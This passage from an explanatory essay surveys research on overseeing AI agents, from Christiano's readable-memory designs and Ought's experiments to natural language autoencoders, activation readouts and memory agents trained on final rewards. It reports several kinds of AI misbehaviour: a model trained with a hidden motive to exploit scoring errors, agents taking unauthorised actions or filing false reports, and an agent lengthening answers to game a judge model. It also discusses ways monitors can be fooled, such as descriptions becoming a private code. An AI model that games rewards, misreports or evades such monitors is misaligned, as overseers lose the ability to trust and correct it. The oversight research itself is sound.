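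Meta-execution offers a partial remedy, since a question can contain a pointer to whatever settles its meaning. In one of Christiano's examples, a copy asks for the smallest element in a list "according to [blue]", where [blue] is an agent that can say which of two things is larger. This gives "smallest" a definition that anyone can consult. The question about cities could also point to a table of populations. But somebody has to notice the ambiguity first, and a question that defined every word this way would be very long. The meaning of plain language is fixed well enough to rule out reading "yes" as "no", but less firmly than the codes in the eight-symbol example.

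The design also makes each step a language task, which looked like a severe drawback in 2016. Learned systems then had trouble sorting short lists of symbols, and this one had to understand sentences even to count. Present-day language models can handle such questions, so the objection is now mostly about the amount of computation. If each sum takes one action, counting a list of $n$ elements this way takes $5n+2$ actions, or 5,002 for a thousand elements, and each action may require running a large model. An ordinary program does the same job with a short loop. The system could leave arithmetic to ordinary software, as today's agents often do, but that helps only with tasks for which such software exists.

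Christiano's more general answer was to train a model to give the tree's final answers directly. The trained model can then answer in one step a question that used to take hundreds, and a new tree can use it for its subquestions. His 2018 paper with Shlegeris and Amodei developed this approach. It loses the readability that motivated the design, because the intermediate results are now activations inside the model instead of messages people can read. Developers can still rebuild the tree for a sample of questions and compare its answers with the model's.

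Even without this shortcut, reviewers can read only what passes between steps. Within a step, a neural network still uses activations to turn the registers into an action. The evidence on chain of thought and stored notes is relevant to a separate question, whether the network's text accurately reflects what the network is doing.

### Whether problems split into small readable parts

The most serious doubt is whether hard problems can be divided this way. Lists are easy to divide, but a translator's sense that one word sounds better than another comes from years of reading, and the translator may be unable to put it into questions and answers that a stranger could follow. Plenty of work can be divided, as assembly lines show, but that is not enough for a system meant to solve problems in general. If any part of a task is too big for one step and cannot be divided, the tree cannot finish the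 task.

Defenders reply that they have in mind vast trees of agents, with millions of steps available. The system could spend most of those steps working out how to divide the problem, checking the parts and writing down what it learns for later use. But a large tree can also spread errors, even if every agent is honest. Agents near the bottom may sometimes return a claim that is persuasive but wrong, and the agents above them decide which claims to pass on. The more claims compete, the more persuasive the winner is likely to be, whether or not it is true.

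Ought, a non-profit research organisation, set out to study such questions with people in place of AI agents. Ought (2018) described two apps for this. Mosaic makes participants work through a tree of questions and answers. Relay doesn't impose this structure, so researchers can see how people choose to divide up a problem.

In the Relay experiment, which ran from September to November 2018, programmers worked on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each player had ten minutes, then handed over a shared document of notes and a shared code editor to someone who had not seen the earlier work. A player working alone would have needed about 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle. The 103 volunteers put in 48 hours of work in total and solved four of the 40 puzzles they started.

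One person taking 90 minutes per puzzle could have solved 32 puzzles in 48 hours. The comparison is not quite fair, because the players were spread thinly, only 25 of the puzzles had chains of more than five people, and there was no control group of solo players. The players were also new to relay, and the organisers concluded only that it is probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

On the puzzle with the longest chain, 41 players took a turn, and none found a one-line bug in the code within ten minutes, even though everything was in plain sight. One participant sometimes needed the whole turn just to read the puzzle and the notes, and made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players began to mark their notes with brackets and strikethroughs to show what later players could skip.

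Relay is therefore a poor test of annotated functional programming, whose computations receive a self-contained question, but a better test of readable memory without the other safeguards. The players' memory was in English and in code that all of them could read, and anyone could rewrite it. Errors still persisted, and players could read every line without knowing which ones to doubt.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

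In 2019 the organisation turned from dividing up work to dividing up its evaluation. This is closer to what a reviewer does when scoring single steps. Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell a true conclusion from a false one. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported it with quotations, either directly or through subclaims. A second expert supplied quotations meant to undermine each step.

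Some judges saw the main claim and the subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and the quotations given for it. No judge saw the rest of the argument or the whole review. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed, and the locality claim relies on this rule.

Ought collected 2,722 judgments. In the table, depth 0 means that judges saw only the claim, depth 1 that they also saw quotations, and depth 2 that the argument went through subclaims, with 4.2 steps on average:

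| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The stepwise method was more accurate than rejecting every claim, which would have given an accuracy of 51%. At depth 2 it accepted only one false claim, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. These figures are flattering because the researchers chose the passing score, and how to combine the judges' estimates, separately for each depth after seeing the data. With three other settings at depth 2, accuracy was 67%, 59% and 55%. Ought called the method brittle and said that the results do not show whether depth 2 is really better than depth 1.

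The brittleness arose partly because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also leaned the same way, with the average estimate for most steps above 50% even when the claim was false. A simple average would therefore have let more false claims through, and the best setting at depth 2 relied almost entirely on the most sceptical judge of each step. This weakens the case for adding reviewers to cancel out errors, which works only when reviewers err independently.

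The researchers also examined nine false claims that the method accepted under one of the settings. In eight of them, judges did not notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that the critic was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film makes political statements and that the critic was excited to see it spread, but the critic was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims seem to add up to the claim, and the judge has to notice that nothing connects the excitement to the politics. The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no quotation shows that something is absent.

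Other errors came from quoted words that meant something different in context. One claim held that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", but the critic was describing immature adults. A judge with the whole review could have worked this out from clues such as a character's college degree, but the clues were too scattered to fit in a short quotation. Imprecise language was again the problem, and dividing the text made it worse.

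Both kinds of error show how hard it is for a reviewer to avoid mistakes, even in arguments of about four steps on a subject that needs no expertise. They do not contradict the locality claim, under which a correct answer is guaranteed only if the reviewer makes no mistakes. The experiment covered only 49 arguments at depth 2, and some failures were due to poorly chosen claims, which better preparation could prevent.

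To reduce the errors, Ought suggested letting the second expert argue in words as well as quotations, and breaking complex steps into simpler ones, but had not yet tried either. Under the same setting, the method also wrongly rejected twelve true claims, and in six of those cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a critic may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, so no single sentence makes the point. Ought expected larger trees to leave room for discussing such nuances, but each judge would see an even smaller share of the text, which is a drawback when the evidence is spread across several sentences.

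## The case for translating unreadable states into something a reviewer can judge

Christiano expected that an agent limited to representations people understand, such as plain language, would probably fall short of the best achievable performance, so he also worked out how an agent might store memories in compact codes of its own, with a translator for the reviewer. He called these codes *approval-maximizing representations* because training shapes them to win the reviewer's approval once translated.

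### Storing a picture in a private code

Christiano's warm-up case is an agent that sees an image and wants to store a compressed version for a later day. An *encoder* $E$ turns the image $x$ into a short code, and a *decoder* $D$ turns the code back into an image. The reviewer never looks at the code. They see the original next to the copy and score how good the copy is:

$$L\big(x,\ D(E(x))\big)$$

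Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to raise this score. Because the length of the code is limited, the encoder has to leave out some details, and the reviewer's scores determine which ones. For a photograph of a street, a reviewer might accept a copy in which the leaves on a tree have moved but reject one with the wrong name over a shop. The encoder would then learn to keep shop names and drop the exact positions of leaves.

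The reviewer does not have to work out which code the system uses. In the eight-symbol example, the encoder could adopt any of the 40,320 codes, and the decoder would learn to reverse it. The reviewer would only need to check that symbol 3 comes back as symbol 3.

An agent must also do things with what it has stored. A person can judge an attempt to turn a winter scene into a summer scene, but not when both scenes are strings of code. Christiano's solution is to translate on both sides of the operation. Let $z$ be the code for the winter picture and $f$ the operation the agent is learning, so that $f(z)$ should be the code for the same scene in summer. The reviewer compares the two decoded pictures and gives the score

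$$L\big(D(z),\ D(f(z))\big)$$

If a person can do the task on pictures by some method $F$, the agent can also learn by imitation. The decoder produces the winter picture, the person changes the season, and the encoder turns the edited picture into a training example for $f$, $E(F(D(z)))$. Either way, the reviewer can give the same feedback as someone who reads the code fluently. Developers can also train $f$ along with the encoder and decoder, which favours codes that are easy to work with as well as short.

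End-to-end training would not need a translator, since a reviewer could judge the final pictures. Christiano wanted one for long tasks, in which an agent might use an observation months after making it.

The design also limits policy dependence, because the reviewer scores later steps through the same decoder. Suppose the encoder stores a 0 in cell 1724 when it sees a 1, and the decoder turns the 0 back into a 1. If a later step reads the cell and outputs 0, the reviewer sees that the memory held a 1 but the system answered 0, and gives a low score. Training therefore pushes writing and reading towards a shared code, much as it would if designers had fixed the code in advance, but here the code is chosen during training.

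A decoder can't show a reviewer which details will matter later. A reviewer might accept a copy of a memory in which a parked van's number plate is blurred, only for the agent to need that number three months later. The code also has to stay fixed. If the encoder and decoder continue training, somebody must save the old decoder so that the agent can recover its old memories.

### From a thousand parts to a million

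An efficient code may contain concepts that people lack, and explaining one of its symbols might take many paragraphs of English. Christiano's approach is to build up in levels.

The bottom level is English, in snippets that a person can read in about five seconds. Larger messages are built from up to 1,000 smaller ones. A person and many copies of a trained agent can handle such a message by dividing up the work, so together they can train an encoder that compresses the whole message into a single symbol of a richer language. A more capable agent then learns to work with these symbols. The person and copies of the new agent can handle messages made of 1,000 symbols, and can compress each message into one symbol of a still richer language.

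Unpacking a symbol reverses all of this, and the size multiplies at every level:

| Level of the language | English snippets in one symbol, at most | Reading time at five seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 5 seconds |
| One level up | 1,000 | 83 minutes |
| Two levels up | 1,000,000 | 58 days without a break |

A third level would bring the reading time to about 158 years, but the plan does not require anyone to read that much. At the second level, the person and the first-level agent review together. The agent works directly with first-level symbols, so together they face 1,000 parts instead of a million.

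But the person can no longer check the translation independently. They rely on the first-level agent to explain its symbols, and they assessed that agent with the help of a weaker one. Spot checks take little effort, since a person can follow one branch from a second-level symbol down to a single English snippet. These checks would catch an encoder that is often wrong, but if one snippet in a million contains the crucial error, a sample of 1,000 will include it only 0.1% of the time.

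Christiano saw no problem in principle with training an agent step by step to use representations people cannot understand. But he said it was completely unclear whether the scheme was realistic, and that he had not dealt with any of the practical difficulties.

### Turning activations into English

The activations of today's language models are in a code that nobody chose. Developers did not train the models with a decoder, so researchers have to build one afterwards. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described one way to do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

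A natural language autoencoder uses two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation at the point where a word would normally enter the network, along with a fixed request to describe it, and produces four or five short passages of text. The *reconstructor* gets only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. If $h$ is the original activation, $z$ the description and $R$ the reconstructor, training reduces the squared distance

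$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. Words, like memory cells, are discrete choices, so the verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning instead, with higher rewards for descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction.

Christiano's loop begins and ends with a picture, so a person can compare the two pictures. The autoencoder's loop runs in the opposite direction. It begins and ends with a list of numbers, with the readable part in the middle, and no training step compares that part with the facts.

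The objective doesn't require English either, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on pairs of activations and summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries by reading snippets of text and describing what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. A penalty later discouraged the verbaliser from drifting away from the style of these summaries. In early experiments without the initial training, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the rebuilding improved.

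The researchers measured quality by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The head start typically produced scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

Two of their case studies are close to the problem of a memory write, since each involves something the model works out early and uses later. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and often ended it with "mouse"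 or "house". This kind of steering worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

In the other case, a user asked the model to do a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on this stored answer. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence one another, supported that account. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only at the answer itself, so the researchers concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive.

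The strongest practical result comes from an audit. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive to exploit known errors in the system that scores its answers. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor then had to find the single cause of these habits without access to the data that had instilled the motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other tools for examining the model's internals.

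That is a real improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on which layer the researchers read. They chose one just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a sign of the motive. Autoencoders trained on a later layer picked up some of the odd habits but not the motive behind them. The autoencoder also added nothing when the auditor could search only the model's first and largest body of training data. Researchers had planted documents about the scoring errors there, and the search worked well by itself.

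Anthropic also looked for signs that a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Descriptions of the model's activations contained such signs 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data. Nobody can directly observe whether the model recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It fell or stayed level when they made test questions more realistic. It rose when they pushed the activations towards recognition of a test and fell when they pushed them away from it.

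Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that these checks show some internal state that separates tests from ordinary use. But they point out that a state responding to artificial wording or the typical layout of a benchmark would pass the same checks. The measure is therefore useful for comparing tests, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend, but it isn't proof of a belief.

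Anthropic reports two further limits. First, the descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model has just read. Reviewers can check these against the text, but they might not notice false statements about the model's reasoning. The researchers therefore look for themes, give more weight to claims that recur over several neighbouring words, and try to confirm what they find by other means. Second, the method is slow. It generates about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to describe each activation. For an agent that makes a thousand memory writes an hour, describing only one activation per write would generate half a million tokens an hour.

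### How a false description can rebuild the state

A verbaliser's description can be false even when the reconstructor uses it to rebuild the activation perfectly. Suppose the activation represents one of eight symbols and the verbaliser has to name it. There are 40,320 ways to assign eight names to eight symbols, and the reconstructor can learn to recover the right symbol under any of them, with zero error. Only one assignment gives every symbol its true name, and 14,833 get every name wrong.

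Real descriptions contain more than a single name, and Šekrst and Geld distinguish two jobs they might do. One part of a description may *identify* a state, so that the reconstructor can find it, while another part *characterises* it by explaining what it does. In their example, a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. Those two words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the state. If so, someone could delete the part about bad news, or replace it with the false claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, and the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt activation.

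Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar method, was cautious about his own results for much the same reason. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not as evidence that the descriptions were good.

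Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, found some evidence that truth helps. They deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the rebuild became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones. But false claims on a related subject also helped more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the rebuild depends on closeness instead of accuracy. The differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. All the claims were about the text the model had read, so the test doesn't show how accurately the descriptions report the model's reasoning. The researchers also expected that, if true claims help more, training would gradually remove false ones, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

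They also tested for hidden codes. If the verbaliser were passing secret signals through its choice of words, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French should have ruined the reconstruction, but these changes damaged it only slightly. This is good evidence that the reconstructor relies on what the words mean. It doesn't show that what they say is true, because a false statement keeps its meaning when it is paraphrased or translated.

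Zhang and Turner carried out the most direct test. They changed only the summaries used for the head start and left the rest of the training alone. Their subject was Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. For one autoencoder, Claude wrote honest guesses about what the model would be attending to. For another, Claude wrote statements related to the text but false. An AI judge later split the descriptions into separate claims and rated how well each matched the text. The table shows the average rating, where 100% would mean that every claim was true:

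| | Honest head start | False head start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the head start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy of claims after the head start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accuracy of claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended up rebuilding activations almost equally well, although one wrote about ten times as much true content as the other. Training the honest autoencoder to rebuild activations better also made it write less accurately than it did at the start. Zhang and Turner suggest that a few true details may carry most of the information. Claude usually quoted the final word of the text correctly even when it made up the rest, and an autoencoder trained to write only about that word still reached 0.67.

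The method does discard irrelevant material, though it keeps falsehoods that vary with the activation. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, training removed it within 100 rounds, because a sentence that never varies takes up room without improving the reconstruction.

The experiment used a small model and little data, and even its honest autoencoder made much less accurate claims than Anthropic's. Zhang and Turner report that Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named people and things, and 24% of those about details. Yet it rebuilt activations less well than their own, explaining 0.61 of the variance, which is further evidence that better rebuilding doesn't always mean more accurate claims. Larger models may do better, but nobody can tell from the rebuilding score alone.

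Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the usual training method makes descriptions of activations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. Chen's alternative rewards a description for capturing the whole range of activations that fit it, instead of one best guess. On three families of open models, it kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes changing the model under study so that people can check claims about its activations one at a time. Its definition of a faithful claim deliberately excludes whether the claim describes what the model goes on to compute, so a reviewer of a memory write would still lack information about its later use even if the method fully succeeded.

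Šekrst and Geld prefer to test an explanation by intervention. In an earlier experiment, researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found an internal feature for Texas. When they replaced it with the feature for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This tests what an internal state does, because if the explanation of its role is wrong, the predicted change won't appear. The rhyme experiment was the same kind of test. But intervention takes much more work per case, and the researcher has to let the model keep running to see the effect.

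### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations without a second model to write descriptions. They calculated how a slight change to an activation would alter the words that the model produces, immediately or later on, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

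Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activation at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Applying $J_\ell$ to a single activation gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output.

When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2-2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" topped the list of readings in earlier layers and "seven" topped it in later ones. Neither number appeared in the text the model was writing. These intermediate results are the closest modern counterpart to the numbers in the copying system's registers, and a reviewer could read them as words.

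Interventions showed that these readings matter for what the model reports. The researchers asked it to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and then swapped the internal representation of its choice for that of another item. They swapped the part linked to words and the remainder separately. Swapping the word-linked part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, although that part typically made up only 6% to 7% of the concept's representation. Swapping the remainder by the same amount did so in only 5%.

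The word-linked part accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer, so much of what the model does happens outside it. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in the past tense and asked it for the next word. It answered in the correct tense, so it must have been using the tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the readings. The word did appear when they asked when the events took place. A reviewer could therefore be badly mistaken in concluding from a missing word that the model is not using a concept. The basic method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

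The averaging step is directly relevant to memory writes. On any one text, the calculation mixes the model's general readiness to mention a concept with how it is using the concept in that text. Gurnee and colleagues average over many texts to keep the general readiness and remove the specific use. In Anthropic's example, once the concept "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. A reviewer who reads "France" learns which concept is active, but not which of these facts the model will use it to recall.

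### Forecasting what the agent will do

A reviewer might settle for a forecast of an agent's next action instead of a translation of its internal state. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) tested whether an agent's activations reveal that it is about to take an unauthorized action. The agents were built on four open models and used simulated tools. Each task had two versions that differed only in one fact, such as a line of policy, that determined whether a certain action was allowed.

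The researchers fitted a simple weighted sum of activations, which they call a readout, to predict the outcome. They compared it with a text classifier trained for the same purpose and with a language model that read the agent's written reasoning. Their measure is the chance that a forecast ranks a case that went wrong above one that did not, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect:

| What is forecast, and when | Activations | Text classifier | Model reading the reasoning |
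|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action, just after the agent reads the deciding fact | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Unauthorised action, once the plan is written | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| False report afterwards, no pressure | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| False report, agent told to keep permissions out of its reasoning | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Forecasts from activations were slightly better early on, when every forecast was poor. The text methods did better while the agents were writing out their plans, and by the time the plans were complete, all the methods performed about equally well. When the agents were under pressure to hide part of their reasoning, activations beat the model that read the reasoning, but their lead over the text classifier could be chance. These results give little support to the hope that internal states will show intentions long before the text does, although the activation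 readout takes almost no compute to run.

All the forecasts were at chance level until the agent read the deciding fact, because the two versions of the task were identical up to that point. The same limit applies to a memory write. If the later use of a note depends on something the agent has not yet seen, the agent's activations when it writes the note cannot show how the note will be used.

Fayyazi and colleagues also found that the readout tracks what the agent believes is permitted rather than what is actually permitted. When someone planted an instruction in the user's name and the agent accepted it, the readout raised no alarm until the researchers recalibrated it on tasks of that kind. Similarly, an agent that stores a false note it believes to be true may show no internal sign of a problem.

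This kind of forecast is an estimate of $Q^\pi$, so it goes out of date as the policy changes, as a process reward model's scores do. Making one also requires training on past cases with known outcomes. The simulated environment recorded every unauthorised action, but there is no such record for a note that an agent might use in three months on a task without an answer key.

### What a translator adds when the write is to cell 1724

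In the earlier example, the system receives a 1 and writes a 0 to cell 1724. At best, a reviewer could learn from a translation of its activations that it received a 1 and is storing the opposite. The reviewer would then know what the 0 means to the system at that moment, and might catch a write that the system itself represents as false.

Whether the write is good still depends on what the controller does when it reads the cell. If the controller forms a plan as it writes, as Claude did when it planned a rhyme, a translator may detect the plan. But a controller can invert whatever it reads without representing this habit when it writes. The habit is stored in the weights learned in training and affects the activations only when the controller reads the cell, so even a perfectly accurate description of the state at the time of writing could omit it.

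Christiano's decoder doesn't have this gap, because the reviewer also scores later steps against the decoded meaning. Anthropic's translator came after the model's training, and nothing in that training made the model use its activations as the descriptions suggest. Developers could try to train an agent to use its states that way by rewarding states and later steps that look right in translation. But that would also reward any state that translates well, even if the translation is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it likely that enough training would turn the descriptions into a private code between verbaliser and reconstructor, though they have not seen this happen. Fayyazi and colleagues did not test their readout on agents trained to evade it. A reviewer could catch a misleading decoder of a stored picture by looking at the original, but an activation has no readable original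 to compare with the translation.

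## The case for judging results instead of steps

A reviewer can judge whether the system's final answer is right without knowing whether it should have stored a 0 in cell 1724. End-to-end training requires only a judgement of the final result. If somebody can check the finished work, nobody needs to read the internal state, agree on a code or build a translator, and the agent can remember things in whatever way works best.

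### How a final reward scores a write

Rewarding results also deals with policy dependence, which makes this answer stronger than it may look. In the one-bit example, suppose the controller stores the true bit with probability $w$ and copies what it reads with probability $p$. Its chance of success is

$$J = wp + (1-w)(1-p)$$

As $w$ rises, $J$ changes at a rate of $2p-1$, which is the difference in value between the two writes. Training therefore moves the controller towards whichever write works better with how it currently reads memory, without anyone having to measure $p$.

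For long tasks, developers can add a *critic*, a second network that learns to estimate the final reward from the current situation. A memory write that raises the estimate gets credit immediately. The critic learns from the current policy's runs, so its estimate reflects how the system will use what it stores, even if no person could explain that use.

### Learning to keep notes on a conversation

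Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, applied this idea to language models that keep notes on long conversations and later answer questions about them. One model, the Memory Manager, writes the notes, and another, the Answer Agent, reads them. For each new piece of information, the Memory Manager looks at related notes and chooses one of four operations:

- ADD creates a new note.
- UPDATE rewrites an existing one.
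- DELETE removes one.
- NOOP leaves the notes as they are.

An Answer Agent that stays fixed during this stage then uses the resulting notes to answer a question. The reward depends only on whether its answer exactly matches the reference answer. Nobody labels the individual operations; Yan and colleagues considered such labeling impractical.

In one conversation, a man called Andrew adopts a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout. An untrained manager treated the second adoption as a contradiction, deleted two notes about Buddy and added one about Scout. The trained manager updated the first note to mention both dogs, so the Answer Agent could correctly say that Andrew had two.

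Yan and colleagues then trained the Answer Agent with the same kind of reward. It receives 60 notes from a similarity search and has to pick out the relevant ones before it answers. The whole procedure used only 152 training questions. The table gives results on 1,307 other questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of conversations that run to about 600 turns. All four systems use the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. Mem0 is an existing system in which an untrained model chooses among the same operations, and PPO and GRPO are two reinforcement learning algorithms:

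| System | Word overlap with the reference answer (F1) | Score from a judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 30.41 | 45.68 |
| Imitation of GPT-5 | 42.81 | 58.76 |
| Memory-R1 with PPO | 41.05 | 57.54 |
| Memory-R1 with GRPO | 45.02 | 62.74 |

The best reinforcement learning version improved on Mem0 by 48% in word overlap and 37% in the judge's score. But imitating GPT-5 gave about three quarters of the gain in the judge's score and did slightly better than the other reinforcement learning version. On a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the judge's scores for GRPO and imitation were almost equal, at 61.51 and 61.13. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn memory management from final rewards without a teacher to copy, but weaker evidence that it learns better this way than by imitating a good teacher.

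The value of reading notes and the value of writing them depend closely on each other. Training the Answer Agent raised the judge's score by 5.05 points when the Llama model managed the notes, and by 15.76 points when the stronger GPT-4o-mini did.

Later work, such as *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026), also treats memory management as something for agents to learn.

### Seven hundred rewrites and one reward

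The agent in *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a simpler memory. It reads a long document in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens and keeps notes of up to 1,024 tokens. After each chunk, it replaces the notes with a new version. At the end, it answers the question using only the notes. It has the question from the start, so choosing what to keep is easier than it was for the Memory Manager.

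A document of 3.5 million tokens requires about 700 rewrites, but a simple program checks only the final answer. The agent attempts each training question 16 times. If $R_i$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, every rewrite in attempt $i$ receives the same credit:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} R_k$$

Suppose 12 attempts succeed. Every rewrite in those 12 receives +0.25, and every rewrite in the other four receives −0.75.

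This crude rule worked well. Yu and colleagues trained their two agents on documents of up to 60,000 tokens. The larger agent answered 80.47% of test questions correctly with documents of 7,000 tokens and 71.09% with documents of 3.5 million, a drop of 12 questions out of 128. The underlying model, reading the text directly, fell from 75.00% at 7,000 tokens to 2.34% at 896,000. An agent that took notes in the same way but had no reinforcement learning also declined substantially as documents grew, so the training mattered as well as the design.

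In one failed run whose notes are printed, the question asked for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier had worked as a software engineer. At turn 289 the agent read that Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters in Mumbai, and noted it. By then its notes were full of other companies, including pizza chains and tour operators, and on the next turn the length limit cut off the Tata entry before the word "Mumbai". When the agent later learned that Warrier had worked for Tata, it answered Faridabad, because its notes contained a stray line about a headquarters there. In training, the sensible note at turn 289 of a run like this would get the same −0.75 as the hundreds of useless ones.

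In another failed run, the question was about the younger brother of an episode's guest star. The agent read that Brian Doyle-Murray is Bill Murray's older brother but dismissed this as not directly relevant, because it did not yet know who the guest stars were. When it found out 72 turns later, it no longer had the fact it needed. A reviewer scoring the step at the time would have had the same difficulty judging the fact's relevance. An agent trained on final rewards can at least learn a general habit, such as keeping facts about brothers when the question asks for one.

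### Whether the notes stay readable

The notes that the two teams printed are in ordinary English, and anyone who reads the ones about Warrier can find the line that breaks off. But the evidence is only a few examples. Yu and colleagues did not measure readability, and Yan and colleagues used three measures to score the answers but none to score the notes.

Readable notes can also be wrong without affecting the reward. One update that Yan and colleagues present as a success describes a woman as allergic to "most reptiles, including turtles and cockroaches". Training puts no pressure on the agent to correct the note unless a question depends on whether cockroaches are reptiles.

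The notes probably stayed readable for reasons other than the reward. Both teams started with models that had learned from human text. Training in MemAgent and in the GRPO version of Memory-R1 also included a penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour. Memory-R1's Memory Manager wrote for a fixed reader, so the two could not develop a private code together. MemAgent lacks this safeguard because one model both writes and reads the notes, and training changes how it does both at once.

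Memory designs are becoming less fixed. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes a progression from memory that follows hand-written rules to systems that learn both the structure of their memory and how to manage it. Yan and colleagues also see training their two models jointly as a promising next step, which would remove the fixed reader.

Experience with chains of thought suggests that this could matter. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning with rewards only for correct answers and the required format. The model's written reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

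### Tasks whose results come late or not at all

Memory-R1 and MemAgent both had answer keys. Yan and colleagues left out one category of LoCoMo questions because it had no reference answers. That is reasonable in an experiment, but Christiano's problem is about tasks that have no reference answers at all. In such tasks, a reward can favour results that merely look good, as with the party plans.

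Even an answer key can be faulty. In one of MemAgent's recorded failures, the agent was asked for the population of the "country" that contains Brown State Fishing Lake. It gave the population of the United States, about 327 million. The key listed 9,984, the population of Brown County, Kansas. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to a bias towards first impressions, but the question seems at least as much to blame. A reward based on this key would teach the agent to misread the word "country".

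The choice of measure also affects the agent's behaviour. When Yan and colleagues rewarded the Answer Agent with the judge model's score instead of an exact match, it learned to give long explanations even when "Yes" was enough. The judge's score rose from 57.54 to 63.58, but word overlap fell from 41.05 to 33.69.

Results can also take a long time to arrive. The note about tests that fail on Mondays may not prove useful for three months. By then developers may have changed the model several times, so the result is evidence about a policy that no longer exists. A critic can shorten the wait, but only if it has been trained on enough similar completed tasks.

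Long tasks also make it hard to tell which memory write helped. Suppose a certain kind of note raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference takes about 385 runs with the note and 385 without it. If the note adds only one percentage point, each group needs about 39,000 runs. Training can pool evidence from many similar notes, and developers can run thousands of short tasks in parallel, which is partly why MemAgent could learn from such a coarse signal. Developers can't run thousands of copies of a project that takes months and happens once.

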